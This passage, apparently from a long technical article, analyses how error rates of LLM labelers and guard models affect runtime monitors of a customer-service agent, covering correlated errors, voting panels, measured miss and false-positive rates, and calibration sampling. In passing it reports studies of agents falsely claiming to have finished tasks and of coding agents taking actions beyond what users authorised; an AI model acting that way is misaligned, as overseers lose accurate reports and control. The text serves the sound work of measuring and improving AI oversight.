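| Are independent | 39.5% | 1.3 on average |
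| Never coincide | 50% | 1 |

Without resets, a monitor for Rule A raises at most one alarm per conversation, so errors concentrated in a few conversations cause fewer false alarms than the same number spread over many. If false positives always coincided, about one alarm in 12 would be real, compared with one in 420 if they were independent. To reach one in 12 with independent errors, the shop would need a labeler that produces one-fiftieth as many false positives.

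For any kind of dependence, the false alarm rate of a rule like Rule A satisfies

*f* ≤ false alarm rate ≤ min(*nf*, 1)

The confusion matrix can't narrow this range. As Ruchkin and colleagues note, the error rates of single detectors leave their joint behavior largely undetermined. The upper limit of the range is called the union bound. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026), a theory of guardrails for agents that use tools, relies on this bound to extend a guarantee about single steps to a whole run.

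If the shop wants few false alarms, planning for the worst case barely lowers the false positive rate it can allow. To keep false alarms below 1% of clean conversations, the shop needs a rate of at most 0.0200% per message under the union bound, compared with 0.0201% if errors are independent. The two limits differ noticeably only when false alarms are common.

The same limits apply to missed violations under Rule B. The monitor misses between 1% and 19% of unverified refunds at step 20, compared with 17.4% when label errors are independent.

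Narrowing the range requires data on how errors occur together. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (2021) describes a similar choice between multiplying several monitors' confidence scores, which assumes independence, and combining them with data-driven methods, which need samples of the monitors' joint behavior.

### When a second chance doesn't help

Clustered errors do harm when the monitor relies on several chances to catch a violation. Suppose the agent repeats another customer's address in five consecutive messages, and the labeler misses 10% of such messages. If its errors are independent, it misses all five once in 100,000 times. If its misses always coincide, it misses all five 10% of the time, and the four extra messages don't improve detection. The second case may well be more realistic, since the five messages contain the same address in much the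 same context.

When label errors cluster, assuming independence therefore overstates the risk of a verdict error that a single wrong label can cause, but understates the risk of one that requires several wrong labels.

The underwater vehicle's monitors are the cautious kind, because one wrong reading is enough to cause either of the errors that Ruchkin and colleagues studied. They also tested the monitors with detector errors that depended on the detector's last five readings. When this dependence was strongest, the formula for independent errors overestimated the recovery monitor's missed violation rate by more than ten percentage points, compared with the rate they counted directly.

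### A Markov model of errors

Real errors usually fall between independence and perfect coincidence. A simple model for them is a two-state Markov chain, in which the chance of an error depends only on whether the previous label was right.

Take a clean conversation, and let *r* be the probability that one false positive is followed directly by another. To keep the overall rate at *f*, a correct label must be followed by a false positive with probability

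*a* = *f*(1 − *r*) / (1 − *f*)

The monitor stays silent if the first label is correct and each of the other *n* − 1 labels is too, so

false alarm rate = 1 − (1 − *f*)(1 − *a*)ⁿ⁻¹

With *f* = 1% and *n* = 50, this gives:

| Chance that another false positive follows (*r*) | Average length of a run of errors | False alarms in clean conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 1.01 messages | 39.5% |
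| 50% | 2 messages | 22.8% |
| 80% | 5 messages | 10.3% |
| 90% | 10 messages | 5.8% |

The same kind of chain describes misses. If a miss is followed by another miss 80% of the time, the probability that the labeler misses all five messages with the repeated address is 0.1 × 0.8⁴, or 4.1%.

To handle other rules, the model can be added to the calculation that tracks the true state *s* and the monitor's state *ŝ* together. That calculation now also carries *e*, which records whether the previous label set was right or wrong:

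Pₜ₊₁(*s*′, *ŝ*′, *e*′) = Σ Pₜ(*s*, *ŝ*, *e*) × Pr(*L* | *s*) × Pr(*L̂* | *L*, *e*)

The sum covers all combinations that lead to *s*′, *ŝ*′ and *e*′, where *e*′ is "right" if *L̂* = *L* and "wrong" otherwise. The calculation now uses two confusion matrices instead of one, depending on whether the previous label set was right or wrong. The first message has no predecessor, so it uses the ordinary matrix. Rule B now has 18 combinations to track instead of nine.

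Estimating the two matrices requires trusted labels for consecutive messages, because a sample of isolated messages contains no information about runs. The model also has a short memory. It can't represent an error that returns every ten messages when the same subject comes up, or a labeler that over-reports one event while overlooking another. Extra states can cover such cases, but estimating them requires more data.

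### Requiring several positive labels

A *k*-of-*n* rule, a common variant of waiting for a second disclosure label, raises an alarm only if at least *k* of the last *n* labels are positive. If the shop requires two disclosure labels within five consecutive messages and errors are independent, false alarms fall from 39.5% to 1.8% of clean conversations.

If false positives come in runs, the rule prevents far fewer false alarms. With *r* = 80%, false alarms fall only from 10.3% to 8.2%, because the rule filters out isolated errors and most runs contain at least two.

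Its price is highest when the violation is a single event, because a lone disclosure again needs a false positive to accompany it, now at most four messages away. With independent errors, the chance that a disclosure in the middle of a conversation triggers an alarm falls from 90% to

0.9 × (1 − 0.99⁸) ≈ 7%

The rule is better suited to violations that continue for five messages. It catches 99.95% of them if misses are independent, but still only 90% if misses always coincide.

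The same filter would work poorly for verification. Customers usually prove their identity only once, so a monitor that waits for two verification labels would raise a false alarm on most legitimate refunds.

### Asking the same model again

Another remedy is to label each message three times and take the majority answer. If the three answers have independent errors, the majority is wrongly positive with probability

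3*f*²(1 − *f*) + *f*³ ≈ 0.03% per message

and false alarms fall to about 1.5% of clean conversations.

If a model mislabels 1% of messages, the benefit of taking a majority vote over its repeated labels depends on how the errors are spread across messages. If the model has a 1% chance of error on every message, labeling a message more than once is useful. If it is always wrong on one message in a hundred and always right on the rest, the vote changes nothing. If it is wrong 60% of the time on a difficult message, a majority of three is wrong 64.8% of the time.

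In *Same Scores, Different Decisions*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how voting over repeated answers affects accuracy. Their task, which resembles event labeling, was to decide whether a contract supports a statement, contradicts it or doesn't mention it. Three LLMs and Jev, a classifier that chooses from a fixed list of answers, each answered an identical request twelve times for each of 30 contracts. Voting over three of the twelve answers changed accuracy by between −0.40 and +0.41 percentage points. One of the LLMs, Gemini 3.5 Flash, gave the same answer all twelve times for every contract, so voting could not change its answers.

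Varying the request didn't clearly help either. For another 93 contracts, the researchers presented the question in four ways, three times each. Between 42% and 61% of the LLMs' wrong or unusable answers, and 74% of Jev's, came from contracts where all twelve answers were the same wrong one, so no vote among them could have been right.

There is some evidence that repeating a judgment helps. *Towards Human-Like Interactive Speech Recognition With Agentic Correction and Semantic Evaluation* (2026) used an LLM judge to decide whether two transcripts mean the same thing. Repeating the judgment three times raised its correlation with human scores from 0.8543 to 0.8628, and five or seven rounds gave no further overall improvement. Repetition seems to remove occasional slips, but there may not be many of them.

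### Voting among different models

Voting helps less when models make the same mistakes. Suppose the three models in a panel share half of their errors and the other half are independent. All three are then wrong together on 0.5% of harmless messages, and voting can't correct those errors. False alarms still occur in about 22% of clean conversations, compared with 1.5% if all errors were independent. Voting also reduces the miss rate per message only from 10% to 5.8%, compared with 2.8% with fully independent errors.

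In this example, the correlation between two models' errors is about 0.5, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means they always err together. Measured correlations are often near this value.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is an early large study of more than 350 models. One of its datasets contains 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. In a second dataset, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did pairs of accurate models from different companies.

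A yes-or-no event has only one wrong answer, so two labelers that are both wrong always agree. The rate that matters for a monitor is how often both are wrong on the same message. Two newer studies of LLM judges measured this rate directly.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The study used 1,000 items from each of three datasets and took the majority of 100 human answers as the correct label for each item. On the main dataset, the models' majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, while the best single model was right 71.8% of the time. A majority vote of independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the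 time, compared with the 0.02% expected if their errors were independent.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested newer models on a different task, choosing the better of two responses. Their main panel had five small open-weight models with two prompts each. They also tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. These three were right 91–93% of the time, but pairs of them were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent.

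Both studies convert the average correlation *ρ* into an effective number of independent judges:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

| Panel | Average error correlation | Effective number of judges |
|---|---|---|
| Nine models from seven families (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Five open-weight models, two prompts each (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 1.4 |
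| Six frontier and five open-weight models (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.19 | 3.8 |

As the number of judges *n* grows, the effective number of independent judges approaches 1/*ρ*. At a correlation of *ρ* = 0.39, a panel of any size could therefore be worth at most about 2.6 independent judges.

If the shop's three labelers had error correlations between 0.39 and 0.56, and all three made each shared error, a majority vote would still raise false alarms on roughly 18% to 25% of clean conversations. This is only a rough guide, because neither study asked models to label events in conversations, and the models' error rates were much higher than 1%.

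Some apparent shared errors may be mistakes in the reference answers. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions in a popular benchmark that all 37 tested models got wrong, and some of those questions were flawed. Such mistakes probably don't explain most of the correlation. When Hossain and colleagues randomly reversed up to 10% of their reference labels, the average correlation only moved from 0.208 to 0.226. On items where at least 80% of people agreed, Kohli found that the effective number of judges rose only to 2.7.

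### What makes a panel more independent

In Kohli's tests, rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels and raising the temperature (which makes a model's output more random) left the effective number at about 2.2. Asking the models to reason step by step reduced it to 1.9. More elaborate ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap to an independent panel.

Mixing strong and weak models makes a panel's errors more independent still, but the weaker models also add many errors of their own, which can make the majority vote less accurate. In the tests by Hossain and colleagues, errors of frontier models had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of small open-weight models. A mixed panel of eleven was therefore worth 3.8 independent judges, compared with 1.9 for the six frontier models alone. Yet the mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, while GPT-5.6, Claude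 Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 reached 93.3% by themselves. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority of 15 models likewise scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model.

The average correlation between judges can also be misleading. Hossain and colleagues altered reference labels to simulate a blind spot shared by only some of the judges. The majority vote became less reliable, but the measured correlation fell from 0.22 to 0.07, which made the panel look more independent. A team that uses a panel should therefore check the majority vote's error rate on examples with trusted labels.

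Very different models can make the same errors if they work from the same definition. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared LLM judges with classifiers that return probabilities without writing any reasoning, giving all of them the same text for each criterion. On the errors that one classifier, Jev, made most confidently, the LLM judges gave the same wrong answer 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. The researchers suggest that, on rating scales, human raters may have followed conventions that the text didn't state. They didn't vary the text to test this, so other causes remain possible.

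If the shop's prompt leaves out the rule about spouses, adding more models won't supply it. Ray proves that, for single decisions whose inputs don't depend on the guardrail, no ensemble can beat the best trade-off between false blocks and misses that its information allows. A vote can bring a poor labeler closer to that limit, but going beyond it takes new information. For Rule A, the shop could let the labeler look up whose address appears in a message, which would settle some cases that no number of models could decide from the conversation alone.

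## How often LLM labelers are wrong

The calculations so far use a labeler that wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages and misses 10% of events. Studies from 2025 and 2026 report both much lower and much higher error rates. A single labeler's error rates can also change a lot with the text, the prompt or the model version.

### Studies that measured both error rates

Many studies give only a labeler's accuracy or its agreement with people, which can hide a high miss rate when events are rare. *When Web Agents Finish but Still Fail* (2026) compared GPT-4.1-mini with human annotators on 50 answers from web-browsing agents, and the two agreed on 48 (96%). But the annotators had marked only seven answers as correct, and the model missed one of them, a miss rate of 14%.

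*Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) measured both rates for four guard models, which are language models trained to recognize harmful text. The test set had 100 chatbot responses, half of them judged harmful by at least two of three human annotators. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) gives both rates for detecting compliance violations and compares a general model not trained for the task with a guard system tuned for it.

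| Labeler | Test examples | False positive rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier (Eiras and colleagues) | 50 harmful, 50 harmless responses | 22% | 12% |
| ShieldGemma 9B (same test) | same | 10% | 50% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B (same test) | same | 12% | 4% |
| WildGuard (same test) | same | 12% | 2% |
| General model (*COGNIT-Guard*) | 369 violations, 238 harmless requests | 35.7% | 15.4% |
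| Tuned guard system (same test) | same | 0.4% | 1.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini (*When Web Agents Finish but Still Fail*) | 7 correct, 43 incorrect answers | 2% | 14% |
| Claude Code's classifier (Anthropic) | 52 dangerous, 10,000 ordinary actions | 0.4% | 17% |

These rates are per response, request or action, so they correspond to the shop's rates per message. If a labeler wrongly flagged 12% of messages, with independent errors, the monitor for Rule A would raise a false alarm on 99.8% of clean 50-message conversations. Llama Guard or WildGuard would probably cause fewer false alarms in a shop, because the test examples come largely from collections of harmful requests, and everyday messages should be easier to label. The tuned system's rate of 0.4% was measured on the kind of material it was built for, so it could be higher elsewhere.

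The labelers in the table also differ in which error they tend to make. ShieldGemma misses half of the harmful responses but flags fewer harmless ones than the other three guard models. In the shop, a labeler like this would mostly cause missed violations of Rule A and false alarms under Rule B.

### A production judge that missed most defects

In these tests, the labeler answered one question about one item. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied a judge that assessed whole conversations in a commercial product.

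The product is an agent that takes food and drink orders for brands in Southeast Asia. It searches a menu, changes the customer's cart, answers questions and places an order only after the customer confirms it. For testing, a program generated conversations in English and Mandarin with a Singapore coffee brand's agent. Each conversation had five to nine customer messages.

An LLM judge gave every conversation a pass or fail on three qualities: whether the agent understood the customer's intent, kept to the brand's tone and personalized its service. It could also write a note about a suspected bug. A separate automatic gate decided whether the conversation counted as a failure.

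To find out what these checks missed, an analyst read the full conversations and the agent's tool calls. The analyst counted a problem as a pattern only if it recurred across conversations, scenarios or languages. The automatic checks had caught two of the nine patterns found in one batch, or 22%. With so few patterns, the 95% confidence interval runs from 6% to 55%. Across several batches combined, the checks caught about 18% of patterns. In a batch of 100 conversations, the gate reported no failures, while human review confirmed 23 separate defects.

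The gate could not have reported those defects, because nobody had connected it to the judge's scores. It marked a conversation as failed only if the agent crashed, gave no response or failed a fixed check. In an earlier set of 381 conversations, it reported 121 failures, all because the agent had not responded.

Over 220 conversations, the judge produced 125 bug notes, none of which led to a failure at the gate. Of these notes, 114 described problems with the cart or with confirming an order. The judge had no category for such problems, so it scored 113 of the 114 under "brand voice". Of the 30 patterns that people had confirmed by the end of the study, 15 were in areas that the judge's three categories didn't cover, such as safety or keeping track of the cart.

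Zhang and colleagues conclude that the categories and the missing connection caused most of the loss, not the judge's failure to detect the defects. The notes only partly support this. The judge wrote notes on 57% of conversations, but the researchers sorted them by keyword and did not measure the judge's false positive rate, so many of the notes may be wrong.

The judge did best on defects visible in a single message, such as an invented statistic or a reply in the wrong language, and worst when the evidence was spread over several messages. In one test, the customer asked for the total for a flat white, asked two questions about how strong it was, and then told the agent to confirm the order. A judge must compare messages several turns apart to notice that the agent has lost track of the original offer.

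The shop's design avoids part of this trouble. Its labeler answers questions about a fixed list of events, so it can't file a disclosure under "brand voice", and the monitor keeps a record of earlier events. But the monitor can't react to an event that isn't on the list, and the labeler still has to recognize a verification that spans several messages.

The percentages may not carry over to other products, because they come from one agent and from generated conversations with more difficult cases than normal traffic. The problem with the gate is more general. When a check reports no failures, as the gate did, no statistical correction of its output can recover the real failure rate.

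### Writing style, topic and real traffic

Eiras and colleagues also had an LLM rewrite their 100 responses in other styles without changing the meaning. Human annotators gave the new versions almost the same labels as the originals, but the guard models often did not. Rewriting the responses as stories raised the miss rate from 12% to 36% for the HarmBench classifier, from 50% to 70% for ShieldGemma and from 2% to 12% for WildGuard. Llama Guard missed slightly fewer harmful responses in story form, but the share of harmless ones it flagged rose from 12% to 18%. Rewriting the responses as bullet points made all four models more accurate, but only by one or two responses out of 100.

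Topic matters too, and so does the author of the text. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had LLM judges decide whether two smaller models had answered exam questions correctly. He summarized each judge's quality with Youden's index:

*J* = 1 − false positive rate − miss rate

A perfect judge has *J* = 1, and one that guesses at random has *J* = 0. For the judge Mistral Large, *J* was 0.52 on math answers written by Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 on biology answers written by Gemma 3 12B, where its two error rates added up to 91%. A stronger judge, Gemma 4 31B, scored 0.67 on the same math answers and 0.18 on the same biology answers. On biology, both judges were much worse at assessing Gemma's answers than Qwen's. The shop would therefore have to test its labeler again if it switched its customer-service agent to a new model, even if the labeler had not changed.

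Test examples are often tidier than what real users write. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, studied detectors for prompts that try to get around a chatbot's safety rules. They set each detector's threshold to flag 5% of harmless prompts from a curated collection. On harmless prompts from real users, one detector flagged between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on which language model it was protecting. On a second set of real prompts, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model exceeded 5%. Choosing the threshold on real prompts brought the first detector's rate down to between 3.2% and 5.4%.

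Simpler text classifiers also make more errors when messages come from a different collection than the tuning data. In *CyberCane* (2026), three phishing filters with thresholds set for 1% false positives on older collections flagged 20% to 23% of legitimate messages in a collection from 2025. Their false positive rates stayed close to 1% when the test messages came from the same collection as the tuning data.

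### Prompt wording and the amount of text

Adding examples to the prompt can change the balance between misses and false positives. *UDHRBench* (2026) used LLM judges to look for chatbot responses that conflicted with human rights. With two prompts without examples, the model Fanar produced 14 and 20 misses for every false positive. Adding a few examples reduced this to about five. ChatGPT produced more false positives than misses with every prompt.

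Fanar's safety filter also refused to judge some responses, and it refused more often when the response was a violation. A refusal is neither a positive nor a negative label, so the shop would have to decide in advance how its monitor treats refusals. If it counts them as "no event", the labeler will miss some of the worst disclosures.

Longer texts make some events harder to judge. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) compared three LLM judges, including Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with the majority vote of three human annotators on 200 examples of coding agents' work. The judges agreed well with people on narrow questions, such as which files an agent had read. They did worse at deciding whether the agent had followed its instructions, which depended on all its actions across a long log. This supports TRAC's approach of dividing the work between labeler and monitor.

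Showing the labeler less text can help, but it can also remove evidence it needs. Anthropic gives Claude Code's classifier only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The classifier did worse on dangerous actions when it also saw the agent's own messages and the tools' results, perhaps because the agent's explanations influenced it. When it saw only the tool calls, it missed fewer dangerous actions but blocked some actions that users had plainly asked for.

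In other tests, the labelers had too little information. In *SudoBench* (2026), an LLM labeled why agents had refused certain actions and marked 37% of one group of refusals "ambiguous". Most of these labels disappeared once the labeler could read the agents' full responses. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), showing three judges the source material raised their F1 scores from about 0.2 to between 0.34 and 0.48. F1 combines precision with the share of real cases found.

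Giving an LLM labeler more information doesn't always reduce its misses. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) tested LLMs that decide whether a coding agent's action goes beyond what the user allowed. Adding tool outputs and details about the action's target left the overall miss rate at about 60%, while the false positive rate fell from 25% to 16%. With both additions, Claude Sonnet 5's miss rate fell from 80% to 56%, but GPT-5.6 Luna's rose from 36% to 53%. The shop would therefore have to test how much of the conversation to give its own labeler.

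### Repeated runs and model updates

An LLM can label the same text differently on different runs. Setting its temperature to zero makes this less common but doesn't eliminate it. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that this setting reduced the share of changed verdicts from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran four newer judges ten times each at temperature zero and found flip rates from 0.13%, for Claude Haiku 4.5, to 9.7%. In one *Rating Roulette* (2025) test, Qwen 3 gave the same judgment in all three runs only 61.3% of the time.

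These judges were rating or comparing chatbot responses, which probably involves more borderline cases than deciding whether an agent disclosed an address. But even at the lowest of Ayyagari's rates, about 6% of 50-message conversations would contain at least one flipped label if labels flipped independently. An auditor who relabels an old conversation may therefore get a different verdict from the live monitor's. Storing the original labels lets the auditor reproduce the live verdict, but that verdict may still be wrong.

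Replacing the model can change far more labels than running it again. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) had 20 recent models review papers submitted to ICLR 2027, a machine-learning conference. On 183 randomly chosen papers, Claude Opus 5.5's acceptance rate was 52 percentage points lower than Claude Opus 4.6's. On 60 papers, the rate fell by 53 points between two Gemini versions. Running the same model again on up to 24 papers changed one to five verdicts, and changing the prompt or the surrounding software moved a model's acceptance rate by at most 25 points.

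The conference had not yet announced its decisions, so these figures measure how much the verdicts changed, not which version was right. On a smaller set of papers, the two Opus versions' acceptance rates differed by 44 percentage points, but their rankings were fairly similar, with a correlation of 0.73, so the newer version was mainly stricter.

Newer model versions are not always better labelers. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay scoring, agreement with the reference scores rose from Claude Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5, then fell with Sonnet 4.6. All five version changes in the study made the judge noticeably stricter or more lenient, and the direction varied even within one company's models.

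Updating a language model can also change the error rates of a labeler that depends on it, even if the labeler itself stays the same. Some guardrails use a probe, a small classifier that reads the internal activations of a language model. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, kept such probes and their thresholds fixed while updating the language model. The false positive rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons, and in the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. After another update, the probe flagged fewer harmless prompts, but the share of harmful prompts it detected fell from 73.8% to 36.5%.

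The probe did not become much worse at ranking harmful prompts above harmless ones in any of these cases, so a test of ranking quality alone would have missed the problem. The false positive rate returned to its target in the nine comparisons where Shire and Kim reset the threshold using harmless prompts they had kept. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) recommends testing a new judge on a fixed set of examples from its own field before using its scores for anything important.

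### When people disagree about the right label

Most of these error rates depend on labels from people or from an answer key, and those labels can be wrong too. In *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), judges looked for factual errors in answers based on source documents. The answer key recorded only whether an answer repeated one false claim that the researchers had planted. According to this key, the judges produced many false positives. When people reread 25 of them, they found that 22 answers contained some other real error, two had the wrong label in the key and one was unclear, so none was a confirmed mistake by the judge. People also checked nine apparent misses and found that six were real mistakes by the judges.

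Human annotators also miss defects. Zhang and colleagues had two annotators independently check 80 of the ordering agent's conversations for defects, using the same written guide. The annotators agreed on 72 conversations, or 90%. But one found defects in 15 conversations and the other in nine, and they agreed on only eight of the 16 conversations in which at least one of them saw a defect. In seven of the eight disagreements, one annotator had missed a real defect. A labeler that found all of these defects would appear to produce false positives if the shop compared it with either annotator alone.

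Other disagreements arise because nobody has defined the event precisely. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) cites two experiments at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in which two committees independently reviewed about 10% of the submissions. One committee rejected roughly half of the papers that the other accepted, so no labeler, however capable, could agree with both.

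Models also disagree about vague labels. In *SudoBench*, Claude Haiku agreed with Claude Opus on 95.5% of the refusals that Opus attributed to missing authorization, but on only 38.0% of those that Opus called "unrelated". An average over both labels would hide how unreliable the "unrelated" label is.

A natural reply is that sharper definitions would remove many of these errors. The study of permission checks in coding agents provides good evidence for this. The researchers took the requests that three products had sent to their LLM checkers and added an explicit statement of what the user had authorized:

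| Product | Miss rate without and with the statement | False positive rate without and with the statement |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% → 8% | 42% → 2% |
| Codex | 92% → 20–26% | 10% → 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% → 20% | 29% → 2% |

Both rates fell for all three products. Making a checker stricter or more lenient would normally lower one rate and raise the other, so the statement must have helped the checkers tell permitted actions from forbidden ones. The miss rates are rough because they come from only 24, 84 and 35 forbidden actions.

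Using a stronger model from the same company helped less. It did not reduce misses for Codex or Qwen Code. Claude Code missed fewer forbidden actions, but only because the stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, refused to answer, and Claude Code blocks an action when it gets no answer. Claude Code also blocked 134 of 224 permitted actions, up from 23.

Anthropic found a similar gap in its own tests. In most of the misses it examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. For example, a request to clean up a proposed code change doesn't authorize the agent to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried rewording the prompt, but every new wording did more harm than good. A general instruction may not be enough, because the correct label depends on what the particular user has allowed.

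Some errors remain even when the definition is clear. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested whether LLM judges could detect agents that claimed to have finished a task when they had not. The study measured AUROC, the probability that a judge gives a randomly chosen false claim of completion a higher score than a randomly chosen other case, so guessing gives 0.5. On one benchmark, five judge models with various prompts never exceeded 0.65, even with a full description of the task. On another, the researchers told GPT-4o that if a log contains only requests to read data, the agent can't have completed a task that requires changing data. Its AUROC rose from 0.394 to 0.537, still close to guessing. A program could check for this condition directly, so it would be better to treat it as an exact event.

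The shop can use disagreement to improve its definitions. If two people label the same conversations and disagree about how to treat a spouse on a shared account, the shop should settle that question in the LLM labeler's prompt before measuring error rates. If one of them overlooked an address, only the label needs correcting.

### What to assume about an untested labeler

If the shop buys a labeler with published error rates of 1% for false positives and 10% for misses but doesn't test it on its own conversations, it can't assume the labeler will do as well on them. If the labeler's false positive rate rose by the same factors as the detector's did when Tehabsim and colleagues tested it on real prompts, the monitor for Rule A would raise false alarms on 69% to 94% of clean conversations instead of 39.5%.

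Without a test, the shop also can't predict whether a rule will produce mainly false alarms or mainly missed violations. The same rewriting made three guard models miss more harmful text and a fourth flag more harmless text.

An LLM labeler is probably more accurate on events visible in a single message than on events spread over a conversation, and on clearly defined events than on vague ones. This helps in choosing which events to monitor, but it doesn't provide an error rate for any of them. A labeler's results on ordinary text also don't limit how often it could be wrong on text written to mislead it. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that safety judges were often close to chance on the output of attacks.

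To get usable error rates, the shop needs trusted labels for a sample of its own conversations, with enough real events to measure misses as well as false positives. It should repeat the measurement whenever it changes the labeler's model or prompt, switches its agent to a new model or starts serving customers in another language.

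## Estimating a labeler's error rates from human-checked samples

A calibration set is a collection of examples with trusted labels. To build one, the shop samples messages from its own conversations and has staff decide which events occurred in each. It then runs the labeler on the same messages, and the labeler's error rates on this sample estimate its false positive rate *f* and miss rate *m*. If the set contains 2,000 messages without a disclosure and the labeler flags 20 of them, the estimate of *f* is 1%. Another 2,000 messages would probably give a slightly different number, so the estimate needs a confidence interval.

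The textbook interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, works badly when errors are rare. If the sample contains no errors, the interval has zero width, even though the labeler's true error rate may not be zero. The Clopper–Pearson interval avoids this problem. Its upper limit is the error rate at which the observed number of errors or fewer would occur 2.5% of the time. Its lower limit is the rate at which the observed number or more would occur 2.5% of the time. For 20 errors in 2,000 messages, the interval runs from 0.61% to 1.54%.

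### From messages to conversations

Under Rule A, the false alarm rate 1 − (1 − *f*)⁵⁰ rises with *f*, so the shop can plug both ends of the interval into the formula. If errors are independent, between 26% and 54% of clean conversations will cause a false alarm.

A sample without errors can also leave a lot of uncertainty. Suppose the labeler flags none of 300 clean messages. The 95% upper limit *u* is the rate at which such a result would still happen 5% of the time:

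(1 − *u*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *u* ≈ 0.99%

With an error rate of 0.99% per message, 39.3% of clean conversations would cause a false alarm. The shop therefore can't rule out a labeler about as bad as the one in the running example, whose false alarm rate is 39.5%. After *N* messages without an error, the upper limit on the error rate is approximately 3/*N*. To show that the error rate is below 0.02% per message, which would keep false alarms under 1% of clean conversations, the shop needs about 15,000 clean messages without an error.

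It is better to check those 15,000 messages as 300 whole conversations. If none of 300 clean conversations causes an alarm, the 95% upper limit on the false alarm rate is again about 1%, but this limit doesn't depend on label errors being independent.

Clustered errors also make the Clopper–Pearson interval too narrow, because 2,000 messages from only 40 conversations contain less information than 2,000 unrelated messages. A common remedy is the cluster bootstrap, which repeatedly draws whole conversations at random from the sample, with replacement, and recalculates the estimate each time. Kim and colleagues used it in their study of AI reviewers, resampling 82 papers 10,000 times because comments on the same paper are related.

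The missed violation rate depends on both the labeler's miss rate, *m*, and its false positive rate. If the labeler overlooked three of 30 disclosures in the calibration set, the 95% confidence interval for *m* runs from 2.1% to 26.5%. For conversations with one disclosure, the missed violation rate then ranges from 1% (lowest *m*, highest false positive rate) to 20% (highest *m*, lowest false positive rate). The interval for the false positive rate also has 95% confidence, so the combined range has at least 90% confidence.

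### Why misses are harder to measure

Staff can measure false positives without reading many messages. Only flagged messages can be false positives, and almost every message in ordinary traffic is clean. If the labeler flags three of 15,000 messages, staff need to check just those three.

Finding the events a labeler missed requires people to check messages it did not flag. If one message in 50,000 contains a disclosure, a random sample would need about 1.5 million messages to include 30 disclosures. This is why published miss rates often rest on few examples. For Anthropic's Claude Code classifier, 52 dangerous actions give a 95% interval of roughly 9% to 30% for the miss rate, while 10,000 ordinary actions give a much narrower interval of about 0.3% to 0.5% for the false positive rate.

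Reviewing only flagged conversations makes the monitor look as if it missed nothing. In 100,000 conversations, the shop's monitor catches about 94 of the 100 disclosures. The other six are among about 60,400 conversations without an alarm. If staff read 1,000 of these at random, they have about a 10% chance of finding any of the six. Finding none proves little, because up to 0.3% of the unflagged conversations could still contain a disclosure. That would be about 180 missed disclosures compared with 94 caught, so the monitor could be missing about two out of three disclosures.

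### Sampling where events are likely

The shop can find more disclosures by checking suspicious messages more often. Suppose a simple search for names, street addresses and phone numbers selects 2% of all messages, and these contain 90% of the disclosures. Staff would then find about one disclosure per 1,100 selected messages, compared with one per 50,000 in a random sample. To remove the bias from this uneven sampling, they weight each checked message by the inverse of its chance of selection, so a message with a one-in-ten chance counts as ten messages.

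The sample must still include some of the other 98%, because the search misses disclosures that contain no name, address or phone number, and a labeler may well miss them too.

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Pinterest that estimates each day what share of views went to content that broke a policy. An LLM labels a sample of items. An item's chance of selection rises with its views and with a risk score from another model, and a small added constant gives every item some chance. Using the risk score made violations 6 to 11 times as common in the sample as selecting by views alone.

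Relying too heavily on the score makes estimates less precise. In the Pinterest team's simulation, multiplying views by the score made the confidence interval 46% narrower. Raising the score to the fourth power before multiplying made the interval 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score, because a few low-scoring items then carried very large weights. A less accurate score left the estimates unbiased but widened the intervals by up to 63%.

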